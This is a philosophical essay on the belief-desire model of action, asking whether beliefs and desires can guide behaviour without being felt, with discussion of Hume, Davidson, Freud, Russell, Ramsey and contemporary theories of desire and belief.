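# Beliefs and Desires That Are Not Felt, and the Belief-Desire Model of Agents

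## What are beliefs and desires, and how do they explain what an agent does?

The belief-desire model is a view in the philosophy of mind and action about why people, and perhaps other agents, do what they do. It explains an action by two mental states, a desire for some outcome and a belief about how to bring it about. Many philosophers accept some version of the model, and it resembles how people ordinarily explain one another's actions. In *Belief & Desire*, a book-length defence of the model, Petersson (2000) offers a small bet that at least half of people with no training in philosophy would roughly agree with it if forced to give an opinion.

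Nora walks to the kitchen because she wants tea and believes there is some there. If she had believed instead that the tin was empty and the corner shop was open, the same desire would have led her to put on her coat. If she had just drunk two cups and wanted no more, she would have stayed in her chair, even though she still believed there was tea in the kitchen. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of someone who believes that it will rain. She will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and believes that an umbrella will keep the water off. A person who enjoys getting wet can be just as sure that it will rain and still leave the umbrella at home.

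A "belief" in this sense is the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be so. This includes creeds and convictions, but also ordinary beliefs, such as that she has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. She can believe something without reflecting on it or doubting it. "Desire" is just as broad and includes cravings, preferences, aims and any other state of being in favour of something's being so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports that philosophers group these states as "pro attitudes" and disagree about whether they are fundamentally one kind of state or many. Theories also differ widely on what makes it true that a person has a given belief or desire.

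Beliefs and desires are both intentional states, which means only that they are about something. ("Intentional" is a technical term here and does not mean "on purpose".) A "that" clause can state what a belief is about, as in "Nora believes that there is tea in the kitchen". Her desire for tea seems to be about a thing, but presumably only drinking some soon would satisfy it, not owning a cup she never drank or drinking one ten years from now. So the desire also has a content that a "that" clause can state, namely that she drink some tea in the near future. Hopes, fears and suspicions have the same sort of content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* divides all these states into a belief-like group, which includes suspecting and expecting, and a desire-like group, which includes wishing and hoping.

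### Why it takes two states

David Hume contributed most to the modern form of the model. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he criticized the common talk of a "combat of passion and reason", in which the two are rival forces and reason should win. Mattey's commentary on the section, also titled *Of the influencing motives of the will*, traces this view at least as far back as Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as its most prominent advocates.

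Hume denied that reasoning alone can move a person to act. A person can learn by reasoning that one thing leads to another, but that knowledge won't move her unless she cares about one of the two. Nora can know that hot water and dried leaves make tea, but if she doesn't care about tea or anything it might do for her, knowing this won't get her to fill a kettle.

Desire without belief does not produce action either. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, says that to act on a desire, an agent must have beliefs about how things are, which actions are possible, and what those actions would probably change. Someone who wanted tea but had no such beliefs would have no way to act on the desire. Pettit also points out that the belief-desire model identifies desire by its role alongside belief in producing action, rather than by any particular feeling.

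Some philosophers still reject Hume's claim that belief alone cannot motivate action. They hold that judging an act to be good, or judging that one ought to do it, can move a person to act without any prior desire.

### Direction of fit

Beliefs and desires need each other, and the usual account of how they differ comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) retells her example. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down whatever he puts in his basket. If the basket doesn't match their lists, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket.

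A belief should match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". If Nora believes the tin is full when it is empty, she is mistaken, but she makes no mistake if she merely wants it to be full.

The metaphor has proved hard to explain in literal terms. Petersson observes that it cannot be about the direction of causation, because experience changes both beliefs and desires, and both guide behaviour. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed a test. When someone sees that a tin is empty, her belief that it is full tends to disappear, whereas a desire that it be full tends to persist and disposes her to fill it. Petersson grants that this seems true of most beliefs and desires but finds exceptions. Hume had already noted that the absence of a thing sometimes weakens our liking for it. Some desires also last while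 their object is present. For example, a person enjoying a warm bath wants to be in it, sees that she is, and acts to stay there.

Smith spoke only of tendencies and admitted that he was simplifying, so the exceptions don't refute him. But they do suggest that how a desire responds to evidence depends on what it is a desire for. Others describe the difference by saying that beliefs ought to fit the world, while the world ought to fit desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, there is little sign of a consensus. The asymmetry about mistakes is more secure than these accounts of the difference.

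### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers accepted that a belief and a desire can supply a reason for an action but denied that the reason causes it. Influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, they held that a causal explanation accounts for an event by a general law, as when we explain a kettle's whistle by how gases behave under pressure. They thought that giving someone's reason instead shows how the action fits into a larger pattern of sensible conduct. Donald Davidson attacked this view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, credits him with demolishing the consensus so thoroughly that many now regard the causal view as obviously true.

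Davidson called the belief and desire that explain an action its "primary reason". His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* relates it, is a man who flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do so. Flipping it also alerts a prowler he doesn't know is outside. Flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the prowler are one event under different descriptions. The man turned on the light intentionally but alerted the prowler unintentionally, and his desire and belief explain the difference.

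Davidson argues that the reasons people act on cause their actions, because a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose Nora wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen. She also wants to escape a tedious guest, and believes the kitchen is empty. She goes to the kitchen. Either pair of states would make sense of her going, but she may have gone only to escape, even though she did want tea. If so, the reason she acted on can't be distinguished by its making better sense of what she did, since both reasons make good sense of it. On Davidson's view, the difference is that her desire to escape and her belief that the kitchen was empty caused her to go, while her desire for tea and her belief that there was some in the kitchen did not.

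According to Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, the main support for the view that reasons are causes is the lack of a real alternative. Fitting Nora's walk into a pattern doesn't show which reason she acted on, since the walk fits equally well with the reason she had but didn't act on. Adding that she walked because she wanted to escape doesn't help, since "because" is the word we are trying to explain. The argument therefore depends on the claim that nobody has a non-causal account of "because", and an opponent could resist it by producing one.

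Davidson's critics objected that a reason can't cause an action, because giving the reason for an action redescribes the action, and a cause must be distinct from its effect. Davidson replied that we can describe a patient's pain as the event caused by the dentist's drilling, even though the drilling and the pain are two separate events.

Davidson himself raised a harder problem. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused what they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. On Davidson's account, then, causation is necessary but not sufficient. The belief and desire must cause the action "in the right way", and Speaks wonders whether that phrase leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'.

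As Davidson held, people usually know their reasons without consulting any evidence, but they are occasionally wrong. The causal view also helps explain how they can be wrong. If a reason is a cause, Nora may sincerely say that she went for the tea even though something else caused her to go.

### What it means to call the two states basic

People also explain actions by other things, such as intentions, decisions, moods and wishes. In Petersson's formulation, calling beliefs and desires basic means that each of these either reduces to beliefs and desires or is a contingent factor that belongs to another level of explanation, and that motivation has no third essential element.

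On a simple version of the belief-desire model, an intention to visit the zoo is just a desire to go and a belief that one will. Nora wants to put the kettle on because she wants tea and believes that tea needs boiling water. A low mood doesn't consist of a belief and a desire, but it may still affect what she does through them. When Nora is in low spirits, she cares less about tea or expects less pleasure from it, so she stays where she is. Critics doubt that every case fits the model, and they often cite intentions as an example.

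The belief-desire model excludes nothing if its defenders can invent a new desire every time a prediction fails. For example, a thirsty man may know where the water is and still stay on the couch. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he probably has some stronger desire, and no doubt that is often right. The solution is to require that the same attributed desire explain several pieces of behaviour. Petersson imagines gossip that a man married a woman for her money. The gossip gains support if he divorces her when he finds out that she is broke.

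### Three meanings of "unconscious"

None of these definitions mentions feeling, so they allow for beliefs and desires that operate unconsciously. "Unconscious" has at least three meanings, and a state can be unconscious in one sense but not in the others.

Calling a mental state unconscious can mean that it is not felt. A state is felt, or phenomenally conscious, when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with toothache. Nora's belief that the kitchen has a floor guides her steps, but there is presumably nothing it is like for her to hold it. She could still report the belief at once if asked. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists have written as if beliefs and desires are not felt, while others claim that they are felt when they are conscious.

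"Unconscious" can also mean not reportable, in that the subject cannot draw on the state when she speaks or reasons deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes a standard way psychologists produce something like this. People memorise pairs of words, such as "bird" with "truck". Two weeks later they have no conscious recollection of most of the pairs, but they learn the forgotten ones more easily the second time. Something from the first session still affects them, though they cannot say what. It is doubtful whether this amounts to a belief that "bird" went with "truck"; it may be only an association.

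The word can also mean that the subject has not noticed the state. Imagine a man absorbed in a novel whose mouth has been dry for half an hour. He has felt a desire for a drink all along, and would have said so if asked, but he doesn't notice it until the chapter ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire compares this with the way people are only sometimes conscious of their toes. A desire that a person rarely notices may still be felt. Other people sometimes notice a desire before the person who has it does, particularly if that person would find it embarrassing.

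These distinctions affect what we can infer from people's reports. Someone who does not report a desire may still have felt it without noticing it, or noticed it but had no words for it.

### Standing and occurrent states

Beliefs and desires also differ in whether they are active at a given moment. Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. He believes this even while he is asleep or doing his taxes, though he rarely thinks about it, so it is a standing belief. It becomes occurrent, or active, when a colleague walks in wearing a plaid tie and Harry winces. Similarly, Ben may want new skates for three months, though the desire is inactive for most of that time.

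A desire can be occurrent, or active, without guiding what the agent does. A man who gets up to make breakfast while thinking longingly of his bed has an occurrent desire to go back to bed, but he is not acting on it.

Standing desires seem to explain things. If a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's counter catches Nora's eye, a natural explanation is that she likes trying new teas and wanted to before she saw the tin. This is a problem for some philosophers, who hold that only the occurrent states are real desires and that a standing desire is just a disposition to produce them.

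Hardly anyone thinks that a belief or desire must be felt while it is idle. A sleeping person keeps her beliefs without feeling them. People disagree most about whether a state can be active without being felt, and a definition of "occurrent" can settle this unintentionally. Defining an occurrent belief as one that has come to the front of the mind makes it conscious by definition, while defining it as one that is now influencing behaviour or other mental states leaves open whether it must be conscious.

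The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire illustrates the causal definition with the case of a man who wants a new inkstand. His desire makes him move clumsily and break the old one, but it has no effect on his thoughts or feelings. On the causal definition, his desire is occurrent even though he is not aware of it. Philosophers who hold that every occurrent desire is part of a person's conscious life have to deny that this could happen as described.

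This case is invented, so it shows at most that the idea makes sense. It is also more like the climber's case than Nora's. The man's desire causes the breakage, but he does not seem to break the inkstand *for* a reason. On Anscombe's test, which excludes anything the agent is unaware of doing, the breakage is not an intentional action. A stronger example would be an unfelt desire that combines with a belief to guide someone's actions step by step, as the desire for tea guides Nora to the kitchen.

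## Why think that a belief or a desire can work without being felt?

The main philosophical arguments for unfelt beliefs and desires start from ordinary things, such as a noise, a slip of the tongue or an evening spent revising. From these, philosophers infer that some state the person didn't notice was having an effect. But an unnoticed state may still be felt, so showing that we overlook some of our mental states doesn't show that any are unfelt.

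### Unnoticed parts of noticed wholes

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that every mind, however simple, always has perceptions and appetites, but that only some minds are ever conscious of them. He used "perception" to mean only representing many things at once in a single state, and "appetite" to mean a tendency to pass from one perception to the next. In the *Monadology* (1714) he distinguished perception from "apperception", his word for being conscious of what one perceives, and criticised the followers of Descartes for ignoring perceptions that nobody is conscious of.

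Leibniz's best-known argument for perceptions we don't notice comes from the preface to his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, which he wrote in the early 1700s. A woman walking by the sea hears it roar. The roar consists of the noises of individual waves, and she would not notice any one of them if it came alone. Leibniz argued that she must still hear each wave a little, because hearing the whole requires hearing its parts, and a hundred thousand nothings do not add up to something. So she perceives things that she doesn't notice.

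The premise about wholes and parts isn't true in general. A kitchen scale that can't detect anything lighter than a gram will register a spoonful of sugar but show zero for a single grain. Each grain has to press on the pan, but it doesn't produce a tiny reading. Each wave likewise has to move the air and perhaps the walker's eardrum, but it doesn't follow that each wave produces a tiny perception. Leibniz could reply that nature makes no leaps, so a perception large enough to notice must grow by degrees out of perceptions too small to notice. This would repair the argument, but anyone who thinks hearing has a threshold will reject the reply.

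Leibniz also argued from waking up. A person who wakes from a dreamless sleep is immediately conscious of perceptions. He held that a perception can naturally arise only from an earlier perception, as a motion arises only from an earlier motion, so she must have been perceiving things while she slept. The argument depends on his view that bodies cannot act on minds, which few philosophers now share. If an alarm clock can cause a perception through her ears and brain, she need not have perceived anything beforehand.

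Even if the argument from the waves worked, it would show only that some perceptions go unnoticed. The walker may feel each wave faintly without being able to pick it out, and hearing a wave is not the same as believing something. Leibniz also thought that small perceptions incline us when we turn left rather than right and think we have no preference. Such an inclination is closer to an unfelt desire, but his claim rests on the principle that nothing happens without a sufficient reason, not on the roar of the sea. Someone who accepts that principle could still say that she turned left because one leg was slightly stiff.

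### Desires that we mistake for reason

A student feels drawn to a party but stays in to revise for a test. She feels no desire to revise, so it seems to her that she is acting on reason alone. In *Hume's (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions*, Qu uses this case to show what David Hume had to explain, since Hume denied that reason alone can move anyone to act.

In *Of the will and direct passions*, Hume replied that some desires are calm, meaning that they produce little emotion and are "more known by their effects" than by how they feel. His examples include kindness to children, the love of life and a general appetite for what is good. Reasoning also produces little emotion, so people who don't look closely mistake a calm desire for a conclusion of reason. On this account, the student does want to do well, and this desire keeps her at her desk.

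Hume explained why such a desire might be calm. A desire that has become a settled habit meets no resistance, so it no longer causes agitation. Distance also matters, since the same good excites a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is remote. The party is tonight, but the benefits of passing may be years away. Hume also warned against confusing a calm desire with a weak one. A settled ambition can direct a person's conduct for years without disturbing her, and she may act on it despite a violent craving for something else.

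Hume argues that since every action needs a desire to set its end, and the student acted without noticing any desire to revise, she must have acted on a desire she didn't notice. The conclusion follows, but the student was supposed to be a counterexample to the claim that every action needs a desire. If the only reason to believe in her calm desire is that Hume's theory requires one, then he has invented it to save the theory. According to Qu, Barry Stroud and other commentators have found Hume's evidence inadequate.

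To solve this problem, Stroud proposed that desiring something is just being in a state that moves you to perform an action when you come to believe the action will bring that thing about. Then, by definition, the student wants to do well. Qu objects that this makes Hume's claim trivial, like the claim that egg-breakers break eggs. A philosopher who thinks that reason moved the student could accept the definition and add that reason should be called a desire.

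Qu defends Hume by arguing that a general principle can survive some apparent counterexamples if it has enough support elsewhere and belongs to the better overall theory. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the student is not herself evidence for calm desires. She could become evidence if we learned that she had also turned down a weekend away, asked her lecturer for extra problems, and been disappointed when the test was cancelled. A desire to do well would explain all of this, whereas a judgement that she ought to revise tonight would not lead us to expect her disappointment.

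Commentators also disagree about whether Hume's calm desires are felt. Qu reports that Michael Smith reads Hume as saying they have no feeling, and that Daniel Shaw takes them to be dispositions to have certain desires if one thought about the relevant objects. Qu disagrees with both, because Hume wrote that calm desires cause "little emotion", not none. Hume also said that people confuse calm desires with reason because the two *feel* similar, which would be impossible if calm desires had no feeling. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, he denied that we ever need to suppose that a passion operates unperceived. Paxman (2015), in *Imperceptible Impressions and Disorder in the Soul*, also argues that calm passions are felt. On her reading, unlike violent passions, they do not disrupt a person's usual ways of thinking.

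Qu and Paxman seem to have the better reading. Hume classed the passions as impressions, and an impression that nobody feels would be strange in his system. If they are right, the student feels her desire to do well but overlooks it or mistakes it for something else. Philosophers who believe in wholly unfelt desires can still use Hume's method of finding desires by their effects, but they go further than he did.

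### Gaps in conscious life

Sigmund Freud relied more on the effects of unconscious states. In "The Unconscious" (1915), he observed that conscious life is full of gaps. Healthy people dream, make slips of the tongue, and have ideas without knowing where they came from. His patients had compulsions they could not explain. Freud argued that these events look disconnected if every mental act must be conscious, but form a sequence we can understand if unconscious ideas and wishes connect them. He thought this was a good reason to believe in such states, and compared it to the way we infer other people's minds from what they do.

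One of Freud's examples was a president of the lower house of the Austrian parliament who opened a sitting by declaring it closed. Freud thought the president expected little good to come of it and wished it were already over.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as strong as its advantage over other explanations. The president had presumably declared many sittings open and many closed. The two formulas are nearly the same and the two words are closely associated, so he could have said the wrong one without any wish causing the slip. Even if he did wish the sitting were over, the wish might have played no part in what he did, just as Nora's desire for tea played no part when she was escaping her guest. Franz Brentano, whose lectures Freud had attended as a student, rejected unconscious mental acts altogether.

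Freud also cited the success of psychoanalytic treatment, which is based on the assumption that unconscious wishes exist. If the treatment works, that is some evidence for the assumption, but a patient may also improve because someone listens to her for an hour a day.

Freud had a simpler argument from memory. At any moment, a person is conscious of very little of what she knows. The rest is latent, and Freud concluded that most of what she knows is mental but unconscious most of the time. Russell gives a reason to doubt this in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He says that when we are not recollecting something, we can find nothing in our minds that could be called a memory of it, and that calling a memory latent only means that it will occur under certain circumstances. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France will say so if asked, and that could be true even if nothing mental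 were going on before she was asked.

Freud doubted that a feeling could be unconscious in the strict sense, because he thought that being aware of an emotion was essential to it. He regarded psychoanalysts' talk of unconscious love, anger and guilt as loose. Often the person feels the emotion but is mistaken about its object, because he has repressed the idea it belonged to. For example, a man who is angry with his father might feel the anger but think it is about his employer. In other cases repression prevents the emotion from developing, leaving only the potential for a feeling. But Freud thought an *idea* could be fully present and active while remaining unconscious.

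So an unconscious wish, for Freud, is not a feeling that goes on out of sight. This fits the belief-desire model, which identifies desires by what they do. But if desiring something is simply having a certain feeling about it, and feelings must be conscious, then there are no unconscious desires.

### Desire as a pattern in behaviour

Russell agreed with the psychoanalysts that an outside observer is often a better judge of someone's desires than the person herself. But he thought that they exaggerated self-deception. People who hate wrongdoers have an impulse to hurt them, and come to believe that punishment will reform them. This belief lets them act on the impulse while thinking that they want to lead sinners to repentance. Russell doubted that most of them had hidden their vindictiveness from themselves. He thought they had just never discovered it, because we find out about our impulses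 only by studying what we do.

Russell began with animals, because we attribute desires to them entirely from their behaviour. A hungry animal is restless, goes where it has often found food, eats, and then lies down. He called such a series of movements a "behaviour-cycle". It tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless something interrupts it. The result that ends the cycle is its purpose, and the animal desires that result while the cycle lasts. The animal doesn't need to have the result in mind. For example, a bird building its first nest cannot foresee the chicks.

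People go through such cycles too. Someone who is reading or talking may eat without noticing, making the same movements she would make if she were aware of eating, and stop when she is no longer hungry. In Russell's view, a desire is conscious when the person has a true belief about what would end the cycle. If she has no such belief, or a false one, the desire is unconscious.

In his most vivid example, a jilted man wants revenge but is too vain and civilised to admit it. He feels restless, concludes he wants to travel, and goes round the world, but the East disappoints him. Then he hears that the woman has been jilted in turn. He believes he feels sincere sympathy for her, but the tropical islands suddenly seem much more beautiful. This is better evidence than a single slip of the tongue, because the desire for revenge explains both why travelling didn't satisfy him and why the news did.

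But the man presumably feels his restlessness. His desire is unconscious only in Russell's special sense, which is that he is wrong about what would relieve it. Russell thought that human behaviour-cycles start from some discomfort, which would normally be a feeling, but his definitions do not require it to be one. He defined discomfort by its effects, as a property of "a sensation or other mental occurrence" that prompts movements likely to end that occurrence, and left open whether there is anything more to it. His theory therefore allows for unfelt desires, even though most of his examples involve desires that people feel and misunderstand.

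Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a well-known objection to the definition of purpose. Suppose Nora wants an apple, and someone punches her in the stomach so that she loses her appetite. The punch ended the cycle, so Russell has to say that she wanted to be punched. Griffin (2015), in *Russell’s Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that Russell had used a similar case eight years earlier against William James's theory of knowledge. Russell imagined setting out to look for his dog in the next street and falling into a coal-cellar that the dog had also fallen into. He would have found the dog, but he could hardly claim to have known where it was. If we take the dog out of the cellar, the case counts against Russell's theory of desire, since the fall ends his search and he didn't want to fall.

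Russell could say that the purpose of a cycle is the result that *tends* to end cycles of that kind. Searches for apples rarely end in punches, so a punch wouldn't count as the purpose of one. Griffin replies that we must then already know that Nora's behaviour is a search for an apple. It is also a walk to the kitchen and an escape from tedious guests, and these kinds of behaviour tend to end differently. To choose the right kind, we seem to need to know what she wants, which is what the definition was supposed to tell us. Griffin also notes that Russell admitted a difficulty about idle wishes, which we don't try to fulfil.

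These objections refute the definition as Russell stated it, but they are less of a problem for the case for unconscious desires. A pattern of behaviour can be good evidence of a desire even if the desire does not consist in that behaviour, just as smoke is good evidence of fire although there is sometimes smoke without fire.

### Strong beliefs with little feeling

These arguments have mostly been about desires. The most direct argument about beliefs comes from Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" (1926). Ramsey thought it plainly false that believing something more firmly means having a more intense feeling about it, since "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted" (quoted in Bradley 2004, *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*). Nora is far more confident that the kitchen floor will hold her than that there is any tea left, yet she may have some feeling about the tea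 and has practically none about the floor.

Our firmest beliefs often come with hardly any feeling, so the firmness of a belief can't be the intensity of a feeling. Ramsey suggested that it is the extent to which we would act on the belief, and he devised a way to measure it from a person's choices.

This is a good argument with premises that are hard to deny, but its conclusion is only that the strength of a belief is not the strength of a feeling. Someone could reply that every active belief comes with a faint feeling of obviousness, which doesn't vary with how firmly we hold the belief. Ramsey said that he could find no feelings in himself that varied with the firmness of his beliefs, but Bradley observes that he was relying on introspection here. Ramsey rejected introspection only as a measure of how strongly we believe things.

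Hume distinguished the strength of a desire from how intensely it is felt when he said that a calm passion need not be a weak one. If the power of a belief or a desire over action doesn't depend on how intensely we feel it, then it could plausibly affect action without being felt at all. This doesn't strictly follow, because some feeling might be necessary even if more feeling adds no power, just as a car needs oil to run but doesn't go faster with more of it.

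### Active states and idle ones

Freud's argument from latent memory supports only the existence of standing states, which was never much in dispute. On Shaw's reading, Hume's calm desires would also be standing states. But the mere fact that the student would want to do well if she thought about it doesn't explain what has kept her at her desk all evening.

Most of the other arguments are about active states, but they don't show that these states are unfelt. The walker may faintly hear each wave, the student may faintly feel a wish to pass, and the jilted man can feel that something is wrong. If Freud were right, the parliamentary president's wish would be both active and unfelt, but we can explain the slip without the wish.

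More ordinary cases are more persuasive. Nora doesn't seem to feel her belief about the floor, though it guides every step. Similarly, a woman absorbed in a book reaches for her plate, takes another bite, and stops when she is full. Her desire to eat and her belief about where the plate is together guide her hand, whereas the man who broke his inkstand had no such guidance.

Someone who thinks that all active beliefs and desires are felt can insist that Nora has a faint sense of the floor's solidity, and that the reader has a faint feeling of hunger that she doesn't notice. None of these arguments rules that out. But Hume's critics complained that he believed in calm desires only because his theory required them, and the same complaint applies to these faint feelings.

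## What makes it true that someone has a belief or a desire?

Whether Nora can believe, without feeling anything, that the floor will hold her depends on what belief is. If believing is just being ready to act in certain ways, she need not feel anything. If it also involves being ready to have certain feelings, the answer is less simple. Whether a desire must be felt likewise depends on what desire is. Someone who wants tea typically gets some, enjoys the thought of it, thinks it would be a good idea, and finds her mind returning to it. Most theories of desire treat one of these effects as essential.

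### Desire as readiness to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory identifies desires with dispositions to act. On a crude version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter, so Michael Smith and others add a reference to belief. On Smith's version, to desire that *p* is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about that *p*, where *p* can be any state of affairs, such as one's drinking some tea. Nora can have this disposition while she is asleep or wants something else more.

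Dennis Stampe's counterexample is a nervous tennis player who believes that if he serves in a certain way he will double-fault. The thought makes him so tense that he becomes disposed to serve that way. He is then disposed to do what he believes will cause a double fault, though he badly wants to avoid one. Smith could reply that the player isn't disposed to do *whatever* he believes would cause a double fault, since he wouldn't calmly hit two balls into the net. But we can imagine a player so anxious that any such thought would have the same effect on him. Davidson's climber raises the same problem, because his thought caused the behaviour it was about, but in the wrong way.

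Ruth Millikan and David Papineau suggest that a desire is a state whose *function* is to bring about its own satisfaction, much as the function of a heart is to pump blood. The tennis player's thought causes double faults, but that isn't the function of such thoughts, so it doesn't count as a desire to double-fault. The drawback is that biological functions, on the usual account, come from evolutionary history, so a creature that came together by chance would have no desires, even if it seemed to look eagerly for food.

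People also seem to want things that no action could bring about. Someone may want pi to be a rational number, or want never to have been born. Defenders of the theory can reply that these are wishes rather than desires.

The action-based theory clearly allows unfelt desires, because it treats feelings as effects that desires commonly have but can lack. Timothy Schroeder, who rejects the theory, grants that on this view "a desire is a desire whether it is part of consciousness or not" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

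### Desire as readiness to be pleased

On the pleasure-based theory, to desire that *p* is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that *p* and displeasure when it seems that not-*p*. Galen Strawson supports it by imagining creatures that can feel but cannot act. Suppose one of them watches the sky all day, delighted when the sun comes out and miserable when it clouds over. The creature seems to want sunshine, though it isn't disposed to do anything about it.

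This is a good reason to doubt that desire requires a disposition to act, but a weaker reason to think that desire consists in a disposition to be pleased. When Nora finds that there is tea left after all, she seems to be pleased *because* she wanted tea, and a cause must be distinct from its effect. A defender could answer that a glass breaks because it is brittle, even though its brittleness is just a disposition to break. Philosophers still dispute whether desire explains pleasure or pleasure explains desire. There may also be desires without pleasure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it conceivable that an agent could want to do her duty, and do it, without enjoying it at all.

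The theory allows a desire to go unfelt for a while. The woman who eats while absorbed in her book can want the food without feeling anything about it, as long as she would enjoy it if she noticed it. But if pleasure is always felt, a creature that could never feel anything could not want anything. Strawson accepts this because he holds that desires for things and beliefs about things require consciousness.

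### Desire as seeing something as good

Socrates may have thought that wanting something is simply believing it to be good. If a parent judges that it would be good to go to a school meeting, that judgement seems enough to make her go. David Lewis argued that this theory conflicts with standard decision theory, and people also sometimes believe that things are good without wanting them. Stampe and Graham Oddie therefore compare desire to perception, holding that to desire that *p* is for *p* to *appear* good. A man can sensibly say that he believes a run would be good but that it doesn't appeal to him, whereas it sounds contradictory to say that he wants to go for a run but that it doesn't appeal to him in any way.

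Animals are the main difficulty for the theory that desiring something means representing it as good. A rat wants to get away from cats and to be near other rats, but it presumably has no concept of goodness. If a rat can want things without representing them as good, it is unclear why a person can't. Defenders could say that the rat represents the cat as bad in some very simple way. But if running from the cat counts as representing it as bad, the theory becomes hard to distinguish from the action-based one.

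If desires are beliefs about what is good, they can be unfelt whenever beliefs can. If they are appearances, it is harder for them to be unfelt, since how things appear to someone is normally part of her conscious life. But Hulse, Read and Schroeder argue that no desire is an element of consciousness, because consciousness presents how things are and desires concern how things should be. Their argument relies heavily on the disputed metaphor of direction of fit.

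T. M. Scanlon describes one way of having a desire, in which the thought of something keeps occurring to a person in a favourable light, so that her attention keeps turning to reasons for it. Such a desire would be hard to overlook, but Scanlon doesn't claim that all desires are like this, so he doesn't exclude desires that never hold anyone's attention.

### Desire as what drives learning

Schroeder bases his own theory on neuroscience. The brain has a system that releases dopamine in response to rewards and strengthens the tendencies that led to them, usually without the person noticing. For Schroeder, to desire that *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive this kind of learning. Nora wants tea if her brain treats signs that she is drinking tea as a reward, which makes her more likely to go to the kitchen next time.

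He argues that this system is the common cause of the effects we associate with desire, including action and pleasure. Carolyn Morillo agrees that the system is the source of action but thinks its activity simply *is* pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence against her view. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting through this system, and rats deprived of it still seem to enjoy tastes.

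On Schroeder's theory, a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them, missing them, or being disposed to do anything to get them. Most people would find this hard to believe. Schroeder can reply that we pick out desires by their usual effects and leave science to discover what they are, just as people identified water by its look and taste before anyone knew its chemistry. This reply is reasonable if "desire" works like "water". But if a desire is by definition something that moves or pleases us, he has found only the cause of our desires.

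Schroeder's theory does explain why the strength of a desire can stay the same while its effects vary. A father is slower to help his daughter when he is sleepy, but he doesn't care less about her welfare. If the strength of his desire were just the strength of his disposition to act, it would seem to fall whenever he got sleepy. The theory also allows for unfelt desires, because a learning signal can be active without any feeling.

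### Belief as readiness to act, think and feel

Whether someone who expects rain takes an umbrella depends on what else she believes and wants. Dispositionalists about belief therefore face the objection that no single disposition to act goes with a single belief or desire. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, traces this objection to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach.

Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Each definition relies on the other, but they need not be circular if we attribute a whole set of beliefs and desires at once and ask whether the set fits everything the person is disposed to do.

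Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a belief involves dispositions to think and feel in certain ways, as well as to act. Someone who believes that a floor will hold her, for example, is disposed to step on it without checking, to infer that it will hold a chair, and to feel surprised if it gives way. A person can have some of these dispositions without the others. Suppose Nora has moved her kitchen bin from the left of the sink to the right. If asked, she says at once that it is on the right, but every morning she carries her used teabag to the left. Schwitzgebel would count this as a borderline case, with no simple yes-or-no answer to whether she believes that the bin is on the right. This seems better than insisting that either her answer or her habit must reveal her real belief.

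Stalnaker's definitions don't mention feelings, so they allow beliefs that nobody ever feels. Schwitzgebel's view also allows Nora's belief about the floor to be unfelt now, since she only has to be disposed to feel surprise. But on his view, a creature that couldn't feel anything would be at best a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini know of no argument by Schwitzgebel that counting dispositions to feel explains more than counting only dispositions to act and think.

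### Belief as an inner sentence or a causal role

Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are representations in the brain, written in an inner code he called the language of thought. To believe that there is tea in the kitchen is to have an inner sentence with that meaning, which combines with other inner sentences to produce inferences and actions. A desire for tea is also a relation to an inner sentence, but the sentence plays a different causal role.

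In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives an argument for this hypothesis. When engineers make a machine handle slightly more inputs or words, its internal complexity tends to grow enormously. The brain is finite but can learn new words and behaviour almost without limit, so it must build its representations from reusable parts. The only model we have for such a system is a human language. Dennett thought this made the hypothesis worth pursuing, but not obviously true.

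He also warned that language makes beliefs and desires look more like sentences than they are. A man who orders baked beans has no particular number in mind, but if the waiter asked him how many, he would have to choose one. Similarly, Nora believes that the kitchen floor is not paper, but she has probably never had an inner sentence to that effect. Fodor's defenders can reply that she would infer this from other stored sentences if it ever mattered.

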